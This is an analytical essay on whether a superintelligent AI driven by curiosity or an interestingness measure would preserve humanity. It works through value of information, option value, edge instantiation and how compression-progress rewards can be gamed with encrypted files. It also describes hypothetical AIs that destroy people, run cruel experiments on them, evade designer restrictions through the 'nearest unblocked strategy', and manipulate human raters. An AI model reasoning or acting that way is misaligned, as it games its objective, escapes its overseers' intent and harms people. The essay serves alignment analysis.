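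A person's share of the world's energy for one day could power about 2 × 10²⁰ operations on a current chip. If an AI needs a trillion operations to find a new theorem, that is enough for 200 million theorems a day. A person can't compete as a source of truths if the AI counts them all equally. She is a much better source if its goal is to learn truths about people, and better still if its goal is to learn what free people do, since it can't learn that from prisoners. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about an AI whose goal is truth in general, and Musk's AI would have to seek particular truths for him to be right.

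Yudkowsky answers the argument from the size of the solar system separately, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. That essay is also the source of the figure for Earth's share of sunlight. It compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who has a fortune of $170 billion. If Arnault gave a stranger $77, he would lose the same fraction of his wealth as an AI would lose of the Sun's light by leaving Earth its share. He won't give the stranger $77 unless he has some reason to want the stranger to have it.

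Put as a formula, the AI spares humanity if

v > λc,

where v is what humanity is worth to it, c is what humanity costs, and λ is what a unit of resources earns elsewhere. Musk points out that c is tiny, so a tiny v would be enough. Yudkowsky points out that if v is zero, no positive cost is small enough. Both are correct. An AI that was really curious about people would have a v above zero, and Yudkowsky was replying to people who relied on the size of the solar system alone, not to Musk.

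The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that humanity could pay for its sunlight by trading. Ricardo's law shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries trade hot dogs and buns, and the more productive one saves one hour of work in 26 while the other saves five in 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it doesn't compare the profit from trade with the profit from taking the neighbour's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their owners sold many of them for slaughter because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

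Readers of the essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected that an AI might care about people a little. Several pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and one compared Earth to a national park. Another replied that an AI could care a little but not enough to keep people alive. If it would pay a dollar for someone's survival, that wouldn't cover air, food and shelter once it was taking the planet apart and they had become expensive artefacts.

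### When information is only a means

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would value knowledge for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement, they agree that any capable mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand. Humans do so partly because they enjoy it. An AI could instead calculate the *value of information*, the amount by which it expects to do better at its other goals if it finds something out before it acts:

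VOI = (expected result if it learns the answer and then chooses) − (expected result if it chooses now).

Suppose an AI wants titanium and must choose between two mines. One is in an inhabited valley, where it will get 100 tonnes if the residents let it work and nothing if they block it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The other mine will certainly yield 60 tonnes. If the AI chooses now, it takes the 60, since the valley yields only 50 on average. If it first learns what the residents will do, it gets 100 tonnes half the time and 60 the other half, or 80 on average. That one bit of information therefore raises its expected yield by 20 tonnes. A million bits about the residents' songs would add nothing to the yield if they didn't change its choice.

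This reorders the whole ranking. An AI that calculates the value of information ranks people by how much they affect its plans, whereas one that counts bits ranks them by how much it can learn about them. It loses interest in a question once it has made the decision, even if most of the answer is still unknown. Worse, people in the example are worth studying only because they might get in the way. If the AI could remove the residents for less than 20 tonnes, it would do better to remove them than to study them.

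The calculation can include long-term benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to notice that odd facts sometimes turn out to be useful, and to set aside time to investigate them when doing so takes few resources. Such an AI might study people for a long time. To illustrate the limit, they describe an AI that wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turns everything else into the best cheesecake it found.

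They think this kind of calculation is the most likely outcome, but that training might leave an AI with some curiosity as a goal in itself. They also suggest that such an AI might replace its curiosity with the more efficient calculation. Another of their examples gives a reason to doubt this. An AI that wants titanium cubes refuses to start wanting happiness, because it judges the change by its present goal and foresees fewer cubes. An AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would presumably refuse to stop wanting it for the same reason. Their objection is therefore strongest against the assumption that training can produce Musk's AI in the first place.

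### Keeping the choice open

Environmental economists have studied the similar problem of whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits favours development too much, because a developer can wait but can't undo the damage. The extra value of waiting is called *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it arises when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before deciding.

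The extinction of humanity seems to meet all three conditions. Suppose an AI would gain 10 units by using humanity's resources for something else. It thinks there is a 10% chance that living people will turn out to be worth 80 units to it, and a 90% chance that they will be worth nothing. Their expected value is 8, so if it had to decide once and for all it would take the 10. If it waits until it knows, it gets

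0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 10 = 17.

The chance to learn adds 7 units, so the AI should wait as long as it loses fewer than 7 units by waiting. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has no curiosity and values people only because they might be useful.

An archive of genomes, brain scans and libraries weakens the argument for sparing people, because it makes their loss partly reversible. If the archive would preserve three-quarters of the 80 units, the AI could destroy humanity, collect its 10 units, and have a 10% chance of another 60 from the archive. The expected total is 16 units, so keeping people alive adds only 1 more. If the archive preserved more than seven-eighths of their value, the AI would do better to destroy humanity at once.

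The economic argument for keeping options open has two further limits. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the option value of not developing land cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, so an AI that expected to learn nothing that could change its mind would have no reason to keep its options open. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), he notes that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But the AI may be able to learn some facts about people only by doing something irreversible to them, as with the woman whose dissection yielded 50 bits, and then it learns less by waiting.

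Sparing Earth may also cause irreversible losses. Uncollected sunlight can't be recovered, and another LessWrong commenter pointed out that the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. An AI that wanted to colonise as many star systems as possible would never reach some of them if it started with slightly less energy.

### What Noah should take

The economist Martin Weitzman suggested a rule for a related choice in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998). Noah's ark is too small for every species, so he ranks them by

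R = (D + U) × ΔP / C.

D is a species' distinctiveness. Weitzman compared each species to a library, whose distinctiveness is the number of its books that no other library has. U is the species' direct usefulness or appeal, ΔP is how much a place on the ark raises its chance of survival, and C is the space it takes up. Noah starts with the highest-scoring species and works down until the ark is full.

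The rock ranks low under this rule because it will survive the flood anyway, so its ΔP is close to zero. Humanity's ΔP is large if the AI itself is the threat. Suppose humanity holds 1,000 books, an archive holds copies of 600 of them, and a place on the ark raises the survival chance of either by 0.5. Humanity takes up 100 units of space and the archive 1. We can leave U at zero, since a designer who set it high for people would have decided the ranking directly.

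| | Books found nowhere else on the ark | Space | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive, before anything boards | 600 | 1 | 300 |
| Humanity, before anything boards | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Humanity, once the archive is aboard | 400 | 100 | 2 |
| Humanity, if it will also write 1,000 new books | 1,400 | 100 | 7 |

If the cutoff for a place on the ark is a score of 3, humanity gets a place only when the archive isn't already aboard. Counting the new books that people would write raises humanity's score enough to regain the place, because an archive doesn't produce new books. A simulation might produce some of them, though, and each one it produced first would lower humanity's score again.

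Whether an AI keeps humanity depends as much on the AI's total resources as on humanity's rank. The Sun's whole output could supply more than two billion Earths, so an AI that controlled all of it could rank humanity far down the list and still keep it. Humanity would be excluded only if the AI had enough higher-scoring things to use all that energy.

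## Could something be engineered to score higher than people?

Even an AI with all the Sun's energy might crowd people out if it could make enough things that scored higher. A general reason to expect that it could is that, if a measure doesn't mention humans, the arrangement of matter that maximises it could be almost anything, and very few possible arrangements are human.

The strength of this argument depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose the scores of possible things follow a bell curve and people score four standard deviations above the average, so that only one thing in 32,000 scores higher.

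| Things the AI could choose from | Expected number that outscore people | Chance that people come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | Less than one in a trillion |

People may well come first if an AI is choosing from a short list of people and the existing planets, moons and asteroids. But an AI that can design new things has far more than a million candidates to choose from.

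In a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the result "edge instantiation". In his example, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by making people happy, and it passes every test. Once it is much stronger, it fills the galaxies within reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. The early tests give no warning because the stronger AI has many more options.

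### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes an AI that searches hard, has a wide range of options, and uses a score that keeps rising beyond the level people reach. Today's curiosity-driven agents mostly don't meet the first two conditions, because they choose among a few actions in a maze or a game. A superintelligence that builds robots and colonises star systems would meet both.

Some researchers have tried to weaken the search on purpose. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the very best. With a million equally likely options and a cutoff at the top 1%, people would be one of 10,000 acceptable choices. The quantilizer is less likely than a maximiser to pick something bizarre, but it is no more likely to pick people than any of the other 9,999.

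A score with a ceiling also helps. If the AI gets one point for any day on which it learns at least one bit, people and a better teacher earn it the same score, so it gains nothing by replacing them. But a ceiling doesn't always stop an AI from trying to make that score more certain. Yudkowsky describes a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The robot keeps pouring because it can always make it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. An AI with the one-point rule might likewise keep building spare teachers in case people taught it less than one bit that day.

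People might also be near the top of some measure for a reason, in which case the bell curve is the wrong model. Logical depth is the best candidate, since nobody can produce it quickly from shallow materials. No one has offered such a reason for the other measures. Still, odds based on a bell curve don't identify any particular rival, and a device someone could build is better evidence.

### A gigabyte from a 256-bit seed

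Suppose a machine picks a random, secret 256-bit seed and uses a cipher to stretch it into a one-gigabyte file that looks like coin tosses. This takes an ordinary computer about a second. The machine shows an observer the file and, an hour later, the seed. The observer knows the cipher but can't guess the seed, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A computer trying a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

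| Measure | Score of the file |
|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise and information gain, about the seed | At most 256 bits on average |
| Learning progress | Error falls from 50% to zero, once |
| Compression progress | About 8 billion bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | The seed plus a short program for the cipher, perhaps a few thousand bits |
| Epiplexity | Near zero before the observer has the seed, a few thousand bits at most afterwards |
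| Logical depth | About a second of computing |
| Empowerment | Zero, unless the observer controls something |

An ideal Bayesian learner could work out the seed from the file before it is revealed. Each bit of the file rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after roughly 256 bits only one is left, and the learner can predict the rest of the file. A real learner can't check that many seeds, so it learns the seed only at the reveal. Either way, the learner gains only about 256 bits from a gigabyte of data.

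Compression progress is enormous because a real learner has to store the whole file until the seed arrives, and can then keep only the seed and the cipher. The thousand answers from the woman who walks to work unless it rains saved an observer about 970 bits, and one file saves about eight million times as many.

The AI could save more by compressing a richer record of the woman. Eighty years of high-definition video of her waking life takes up about 1,000 terabytes, as much as a million of these files. Even if the AI could compress the video to nothing, which is impossible, it would save no more than it could from a million files, which one computer could generate in under twelve days.

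An observer's empowerment depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can only read the file, its empowerment is zero. If it can decide whether to open the envelope containing the seed, it has 1 bit, and if it can choose the seed, it has 256 bits.

The file's scores therefore differ by a factor of many millions depending on the measure. Plain noise scores higher than the file on Kolmogorov complexity, and people score higher on logical depth. But the file outscores any person on compression progress, which is enough if that is the AI's only goal. The file also meets the condition about ceilings. The same seed could generate a terabyte, which would score a thousand times as much, so the AI could keep using more energy and more disks indefinitely.

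### Yudkowsky's objection to Schmidhuber

Yudkowsky raised this problem with Jürgen Schmidhuber, the main proponent of compression progress, at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. In a talk that The New Atlantis (2009) covered live, Schmidhuber presented science and art as forms of compression and mentioned a caricaturist who could capture Barack Obama's face in five lines. The magazine's blogger was unconvinced, posting a Jackson Pollock painting and asking where the compression was.

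According to Yudkowsky's later account, Schmidhuber proposed compression as the only goal an AI needs. Yudkowsky told him during questions that science does improve compression, but that an AI could improve it far more by building a machine that encrypts a very regular stream, such as a long row of 1s, and later reveals the key. The stream would look like random bits until the AI got the key, and would then compress to almost nothing. The gigabyte file is a version of the same method.

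Schmidhuber (2008) mainly uses the drive to explain what infants, mathematicians and composers already do. Yudkowsky's device doesn't undermine that explanation, because an infant can't build one, but it is an objection to giving the same drive to an AI that can.

An example in Schmidhuber (2010) shows how little separates finding interesting things from manufacturing them. A learner lives among red boxes, which reward its curiosity, and blue boxes, which contain only white noise. All it has to learn is to open the next unopened red box. That policy is sensible if the learner has to find its boxes, but if it could manufacture red ones, it would do better to build a factory, since the reward doesn't depend on where a box came from.

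Yudkowsky expects most short formulas to fail in some such way. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a reason. The philosopher William Frankena made a long list of things that people value for their own sake. Many of them don't seem to have simple definitions that separate the good kind from the worthless kind, so nobody could write the list as one page of computer code. According to the entry, this can't be settled without first settling what makes anything valuable. But if the entry is right, a one-line measure of interestingness is very unlikely to be highest in a world that people would want.

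### Doesn't the agent already know the secret?

An agent that picks the seed itself makes no progress when it "discovers" the seed later, because it had the short description from the start. The agent can avoid this problem by building a machine that draws the seed from radioactive decay and hides it for an hour before revealing it. Yudkowsky's device works like this, since it reveals the key to the agent.

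The agent still knows in advance that a seed exists and that the file will shrink. Because of this knowledge, an ideal Bayesian learner never gets more than 256 bits. But compression progress depends on the shortest description the observer actually has, and knowing that a seed exists doesn't give the agent a shorter one.

A designer could try to remove the file's advantage by subtracting a point for every bit that comes in and adding one for every bit the AI saves. The file adds 8 billion bits to the AI's records and the seed then removes almost all of them, so the AI would gain no points overall. But it couldn't gain points from anything else either. Its score would always equal minus the number of bits it still needed to describe everything it had seen. The highest possible score would be zero, which the AI could get by seeing nothing, so it would prefer a dark room to both the file and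 the people.

The designer could instead give no credit for data that the AI's own machines produce. The AI might then pay a stranger to run a machine, or breed bacteria with coded messages in their DNA. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". In his story about smiles, the programmers forbid the AI to give people heroin, so it makes their brains produce more of their own opiates.

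Herrmann and Schmidhuber's stagnation result offers a partial defence, because their ideal observer would expect almost nothing from a file that had long resisted compression. But that prediction assumes the observer has no other information about the file, and an agent that built the machine knows exactly when the seed will arrive.

### Lizard-people

Few people would miss a superintelligence that spent its time unscrambling disks, and it is unclear whether any capable AI would have that goal. In the February interview, Patel raised more attractive alternatives to humans, the things that an AI could turn us into. He asked why an AI would pick humans as the most interesting thing to colonise the galaxy. Musk replied that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots. He thereby conceded that humans needn't be the most interesting thing in it, so his case for keeping them has to rest on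 what they add to the robots.

Scott Alexander asks in his Astral Codex Ten essay whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people. He doesn't know, but he expects that an AI would start to prefer the lizard-people after a thousand years of studying human flourishing.

The Bayesian formula supports him. Suppose a model of people has a million parameters and the AI has observed people a billion times. The next observation of a person yields about 0.72 × 10⁶ / 10⁹, or 0.0007 bits. Suppose also that only 100,000 of the parameters needed to model lizard-people are new. After a million observations of them, the next one still yields 0.07 bits, a hundred times as much. Observing lizard-people yields more than observing people until the AI has observed them 100 million times, and by then it could have designed another species.

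The AI would know the lizard-people's design, but it wouldn't necessarily know what they would do, just as the inventors of chess knew all the rules but very little about good openings. Lizard-people could have friendships, wars and a literature, so anything that makes human history worth watching could do the same for theirs. They could also have most of our logical depth if the AI bred them from existing animals instead of designing them from scratch.

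Something made from parts of people could also score higher than whole people. Alexander imagines that fingerprint formation turns out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about us, while our food culture follows from a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed the remaining humans sludge.

Alexander also considers an AI that is curious only about things that already exist. It would have no reason to invent anyone, but it would also have no interest in what future children might do. It might even forbid people to have children, because they would complicate the world it was trying to understand.

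Programs that reproduce and evolve inside a computer, known as *artificial life*, easily produce new creatures but are hard to keep interesting. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, a single self-copying program of 80 instructions gave rise to parasites that nobody had designed. They were about half its length and used their hosts' copying code. But Tierra and its successors have tended to run out of new kinds of behaviour, which life on Earth has not done so far.

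The difficulty of generating useful new data is perhaps the best evidence that people have something an engineer can't easily supply. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe a self-improving system as a cycle of learning from data and generating new things to learn from. They think researchers understand the learning well, but that how to generate material that leads to continued progress is still an open problem. A language model that trains naively on its own output gets worse, an effect known as model collapse. So for now, a learner can't simply replace people with material it generates itself.

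The protection may not last. Some systems can already keep learning from data they generate, if it is carefully filtered. If a superintelligence came about through the cycle that Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe, it would have had to solve the generation problem along the way, so it could invent its own rivals to humanity by the time anyone needed to rely on its curiosity.

### Does variety protect people?

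A simple score shows when Musk's reply, that variety counts as well as quantity, would protect people. Let each kind of thing earn

log₂(1 + number of individuals of that kind),

and add up the results for all kinds. The first individual of a new kind earns a full point, and each later copy earns less.

Suppose an AI already has 10¹⁵ identical robots and could run another 19 billion, at a kilowatt each, on the energy humanity uses. The extra copies would add about 0.00003 points. Humanity, counted as one kind with 8.2 billion members, scores 33 points, so the comparison strongly favors Musk's position.

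Patel pointed out, though, that the extra robots needn't be identical. He also said the AI might keep humans on Earth and give its varied robots their own star systems. But if variety is what counts, the AI can also use humanity's energy for more varied robots. If each of the 19 billion extra robots has its own design, together they earn 19 billion points, compared with humanity's 33.

People can close most of this gap if each person counts as a separate kind, which gives them 8.2 billion points. They still lose by more than two to one, and a smaller robot would widen the gap. The result depends almost entirely on where one kind ends and the next begins. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note the same difficulty for measures under which a thing is interesting if the observer has rarely met anything like it. When there are more possible things than anyone could encounter, such a measure depends completely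 on how coarsely it groups them.

The designer of a measure could give more credit for large differences than for small ones, so that a robot with one extra screw would count for very little. This would help humanity as a whole, because people are very unlike robots, but it would help lizard-people about as much. Musk added that what matters is variety in types of consciousness, which might exclude many robots, but none of the formal measures includes a term for consciousness.

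The taste for variety may be peculiar to humans. Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that people value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and that this isn't the most efficient way to explore. A person shown a series of gigabyte files, each with the seed that generated it, would recognize the trick and lose interest after the second, but the formula for compression progress scores the thousandth file as highly as the first.

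### Letting a model of human taste keep the score

Hardly any human judge would find the file interesting, so one fix is to let a model of human judgement decide what is interesting. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed this in 2023 in a method called OMNI. They had found that a learner which follows learning progress alone can get stuck on endless trivial variations of a task, because each variation offers a little progress. OMNI also uses a language model to pick out the learnable tasks that a person would find worthwhile, given what the learner can already do. The language model learned human ideas of what is interesting from human writing.

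In simulated worlds, including a simpler game similar to Minecraft, agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. A 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, uses the language model to write the code for new environments as well as judge them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice.

They doubt the repair will keep working as AI systems move beyond what people know, partly because humans and machines learn so differently. A language model also has no special access to what it is about to learn. In fields where human intuition has never been much use, it may not be able to tell a promising direction from a dead end. They say all general intelligences may eventually agree on what is interesting, but nobody should assume that today's language models are already close to that agreement. They are concerned with progress rather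 than human safety. But if they are right, a company that wanted its AI to learn as much as possible would have a reason to remove the human judge just as the AI became powerful, which is a practical problem for anyone relying on the repair.

The judge could also make mistakes that a powerful AI would exploit. In the AutoDiscovery experiments, asking a language model what was interesting didn't lead to hypotheses that people found more interesting. Such mistakes are harmless in a search through tables of data, but a superintelligence that maximised the judge's score would look for whatever the judge overrated most, which might be a string of words that no person would find interesting. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something that we would find very boring but that scores extremely well. A trained judge probably has them too.

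A perfect judge of what interests people would surely give people high scores, since they fill their novels, newspapers and conversations with other people. But it would also score dragons, dinosaurs and murders highly, because people like reading about them. Pompeii draws crowds because a volcano destroyed it. A judge that had learned from those crowds might rate the eruption above any ordinary week in the town's history, even though the residents would have preferred the ordinary week.

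Predicting that people would find something interesting is different from wanting it to exist or do well. The AI also doesn't need living people to make the prediction, because a trained judge can keep awarding points after its audience has died. The AI would have to consult living people only if its designers insisted on fresh human ratings, and it would then have a reason to influence the raters, as the smile-maker did with its opiates. Even without such manipulation, someone would have to decide whose taste counts.

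## If people did rank highly, how many would be kept, and how would they be treated?

Even if designers solved all these problems and people came first on the measure an AI uses, we still wouldn't know how many people it would keep or what it would do to them. Biologists have similarly favoured fruit flies for over a century, but Scott Alexander remarks in his Astral Codex Ten essay that scientists' curiosity about them "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center in Indiana keeps more than 70,000 strains, including flies without eyes and flies with legs where their antennae should be.

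### How many people are enough

An observer that wants to know what share of people would forgive a broken promise needs only a sample. If the true share is p and it observes n people at random, its estimate will typically miss by

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a share near one half, this gives:

| People observed | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
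| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0016 |

The thousandth person reduces the error a billion times as much as the billionth does. The difference is smaller in bits, because each halving of the error is worth one bit. The observer gains about 5 bits on this question by going from a thousand people to a million, but needs another 999 million people to gain about 5 more.

An AI with more questions would keep more people. Treat each person as one observation by an ideal Bayesian learner with d unknown parameters. The next person after n then yields about 0.72 × d/n bits, and if the AI stops adding people once that falls below a hundredth of a bit, it keeps

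n = 72 × d

people. With 100,000 parameters to learn about human beings in general, that comes to 7.2 million, slightly fewer than live in Hong Kong. It would need about 114 million parameters to justify today's 8.2 billion. The cutoff is invented, and nobody knows how many parameters an AI would want to learn. But an AI could quite consistently find humanity fascinating, find billions of people boring, and keep a few million.

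### What a larger population adds

Sampling estimates averages well but is poor at capturing rare traits. If one person in a million has a trait, a population of five million would contain about five people with it, compared with about 8,200 today.

Genetics gives a reason to keep a large number of people. At about 70 new mutations per child, the people alive today have roughly 570 billion between them. Each of the genome's 3.1 billion letters can change to any of three others, making 9.3 billion possible changes. On average, each change that doesn't kill an embryo has newly arisen in about 60 living people. A population of five million would contain new examples of fewer than 4% of the possible changes. An AI that could edit genes might produce the missing mutations itself, but it would then be experimenting on people instead of observing them.

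An observer interested in individuals has a simpler reason to keep everyone, since keeping only a million people would mean losing the biographies of the other eight billion. Large societies also do things that small ones can't. Five million people can't show how a country of a hundred million governs itself, and they would struggle to fill every trade needed to make a microchip. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported in 2010 that, among ten island societies in Oceania, those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Researchers studying hunter-gatherers elsewhere have often not found this pattern.

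Field research on chimpanzees also suggests that additional groups remain worth studying. Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees make tools at Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960. In a 2026 news release, *Scientists Discover Chimpanzee Tool Use Farther South in Africa*, the Wildlife Conservation Society reported that chimpanzees in another Tanzanian reserve extract termites with grass and bark tools, the southernmost chimpanzee tool use yet documented.

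However, an AI that studies societies has only one connected world to observe, and separate societies would give it a larger sample. It could keep all 8.2 billion people alive but divide them into about 1,600 societies of five million that nobody could leave, give them different laws, and compare the results.

### Why an experimenter learns more than a spectator

Children who left Romania's orphanages for families tended to do better than those who stayed. Family care might have helped them, or families might have picked the healthier babies. If both explanations predict exactly the same records, no number of records can shift an observer's belief from one to the other, so their Bayesian surprise on that question is zero.

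In Bucharest, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah recruited foster families and randomly assigned 136 young children either to foster care or to remain in institutions. At four and a half, the foster care group scored about 81 on average in intelligence tests, and the institutional group scored about 73. Because the assignment was random, the families' preferences couldn't explain the gap.

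The children who stayed behind were a control group. The researchers defended this on the grounds that the city had hardly any foster care until they paid for it, and they didn't prevent children from leaving the institutions later. The Bucharest team relieved some of the suffering it found, but Alexander imagines an AI that would create suffering. It might find human flourishing and suffering equally interesting, and make half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens.

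Standard statistics gives an AI a reason to choose harsh conditions. Suppose it wants to know how much each lost hour of sleep damages people's memory, and the damage is proportional to the sleep lost. The typical error of its estimate is

σ / √Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is how long each person sleeps, x̄ is the average, and σ is how much people's memories vary for other reasons. If 50 people sleep seven hours and 50 sleep eight, the sum is 100 × 0.5², or 25. If the AI cuts the first group to two hours, the sum is 100 × 3², or 900. The crueller experiment is 36 times as informative, so it provides as much evidence from 100 people as the gentle one would from 3,600.

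An ethics committee would soon stop a human scientist from running an experiment that exhausted its subjects, but information gain has no term for exhaustion. The experiment would score lower on human empowerment, because exhausted people can do less.

Some of the conditions an AI wanted to test would be pleasant, though perhaps not for long. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, and once they had found out, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown. He adds that the owner of an AI that follows orders can tell it to stop if it starts vivisecting people. Nobody would have that control over an AI whose only aim was curiosity.

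An AI could learn many causes by watching people without interfering. Lotteries make some people rich at random, and new borders put similar villages under different governments. With eight billion people to watch, an AI would find many of these natural experiments. But it would have to wait for them, and the exact comparison it wanted might never occur.

### The case for leaving people alone

The best reply to Alexander is that interference changes what the AI is studying. Musk's AI is meant to observe how humanity develops, and it can't do that by keeping people in tanks.

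Captive animals have misled biologists in this way. In 1947 Rudolph Schenkel described fierce contests for rank among wolves in Basel Zoo, and his work helped establish the idea of the "alpha wolf". David Mech, who spent decades studying wild wolves, explained in 1999 that a typical wild pack is a family led by the parents. Lucy Birkett and Nicholas Newton-Fisher studied 40 chimpanzees in six zoos and reported in 2011 that all of them behaved abnormally at least some of the time, for example by rocking back and forth or eating their own faeces.

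Wild animals also change when people study them. Goodall watched the Gombe chimpanzees at close quarters until they were used to people, as Lonely Planet's *Guide to Gombe National Park, Tanzania* (2026) describes. She also gave them bananas, and critics asked whether crowding at the feeding station had made them violent. In 2014 Michael Wilson and colleagues compared 18 chimpanzee communities and found that human interference explained little of the difference in how often chimpanzees killed each other. The bananas probably didn't cause the violence, but researchers needed data from many sites over five decades to show this.

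An AI that wanted an undisturbed record of humanity would therefore have a good reason to leave people alone, though it wouldn't need to leave everyone alone. It could keep one country undisturbed as a reference and experiment on the rest, which would tell it more than doing the same thing everywhere.

Non-interference also rules out help. When polio struck Gombe in 1966, Goodall's team gave the chimpanzees vaccine hidden in bananas. A strict observer would have let the epidemic spread, and an AI with the same principle would not intervene in a human pandemic or a nuclear war. It also couldn't provide the "age of plenty" that Musk has promised, because that would change how people live. By the time an AI was powerful enough to protect humanity, its existence would probably have changed human history already.

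### Did curiosity protect chimpanzees?

In the February interview, Patel pointed out that humans are also trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and could exterminate them but have chosen not to. When Patel asked whether that was the best outcome humans could hope for, Musk said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness.

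In 2018, Musk had used the same animals as a warning. He told Axios that humans had pushed the other primates into a very small habitat, with some in cages and zoos, and called this "one possible outcome for us".

The treatment of chimpanzees supports his warning better than his reassurance. *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), an assessment for the international Red List of threatened species, reports that every country with wild chimpanzees bans killing them, yet poaching is the greatest threat to most of them. Humle and colleagues suspect that the population will fall by more than half between 1975 and 2050. Their estimates for the four subspecies add up to between 345,000 and 470,000 animals, roughly the number of human babies born in a day.

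*Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that the western subspecies of chimpanzee declined by 80% between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800, and has disappeared from three of the eleven countries where it used to live. *Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* found a decline of 2.41% a year in the Greater Mahale region of Tanzania, where Humle and colleagues thought numbers were stable. At that rate, a population shrinks by more than a fifth in a decade. About three-quarters of the region's chimpanzees live outside the national parks, so Musk's protected zones don't cover most of them.

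Being interesting to scientists hasn't been enough to prevent these losses. Gombe's chimpanzees are among the most closely studied animals in the world, but their number fell from about 150 in the 1960s to about 77 in 2024, according to The Citizen's *Tanapa steps up conservation efforts for Gombe chimpanzees*. Disease has caused more than half the recorded deaths, and the park's small size makes disease worse by crowding the animals together. In a joint statement quoted by the Taipei Times (2019), field researchers said they had all seen the groups they study become isolated, and that chimpanzees were being reduced to living in "forest ghettos".

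Scientific interest put chimpanzees in American laboratories at risk. Researchers sent them on space flights and used them to develop hepatitis vaccines, and in 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a breeding programme to supply AIDS research. Researchers infected more than a hundred chimpanzees with HIV, but hardly any developed AIDS, and laboratories were left with far more animals than they needed. Killing the surplus was the cheapest solution, but a National Research Council committee advised against it in 1997, and in 2000 Congress passed a law to create sanctuaries for them.

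The research ended over the next fifteen years. An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that most of it was unnecessary, partly because scientists had other methods. In 2013 NIH decided to retire all but 50 of its chimpanzees. In 2015 the government gave captive chimpanzees the same endangered status as wild ones, and NIH decided to retire the last 50.

The experiments ended partly because chimpanzees had become less useful to science, but that was no reason to feed them for the rest of their lives. The sanctuaries exist because many people thought they owed the animals something. Britain had already stopped licensing experiments on great apes in 1997, on explicitly moral grounds.

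Moral rules may also protect some wild chimpanzees. Stacy Lindshield, an anthropologist at Purdue University, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Western Chimpanzees Have Declined 80 Percent Over Past 25 Years* that people in parts of Senegal have a taboo on hunting them. She doubts that chimpanzee numbers in the country's south-east have fallen by 80%, but even if she is right, the taboo may not be the reason.

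Curiosity has helped mountain gorillas more. Their number had dropped below 620 in the 1980s, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Artenschutz* (2026), and censuses in 2015 and 2018 put it at 1,063. A Ugandan wildlife official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) says it is still growing. He partly credits a scheme that shares income from gorilla tourism with people nearby. Tourists pay to see gorillas, so their curiosity helps keep the animals alive. But it also brings people close enough to infect the gorillas, which the official considers one of the biggest threats.

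But eastern lowland gorillas are close relatives of mountain gorillas and surely about as interesting. Poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict have reduced their number by about 60% in 20 years, to under 7,000. The two have fared differently mostly because people have done more to protect mountain gorillas.

### Information, existence and good

An interestingness measure could value information about people, the existence of people, or people's well-being. An AI can keep the information without keeping the people. The draft chimpanzee genome published in 2005, for example, would still be on file if every chimpanzee died. The AI can also keep people in existence without doing them any good, as the NIH breeding programme did with chimpanzees. A retired chimpanzee in a sanctuary produces little new information, and science has no shortage of chimpanzees, so the reason to look after it is its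 own well-being.

Information gain, learning progress and compression progress reward only information. Logical depth rewards keeping people in existence, but a frozen body has nearly as much of it as a living one. Human empowerment comes closest to measuring what is good for people, though it does not account for pain.
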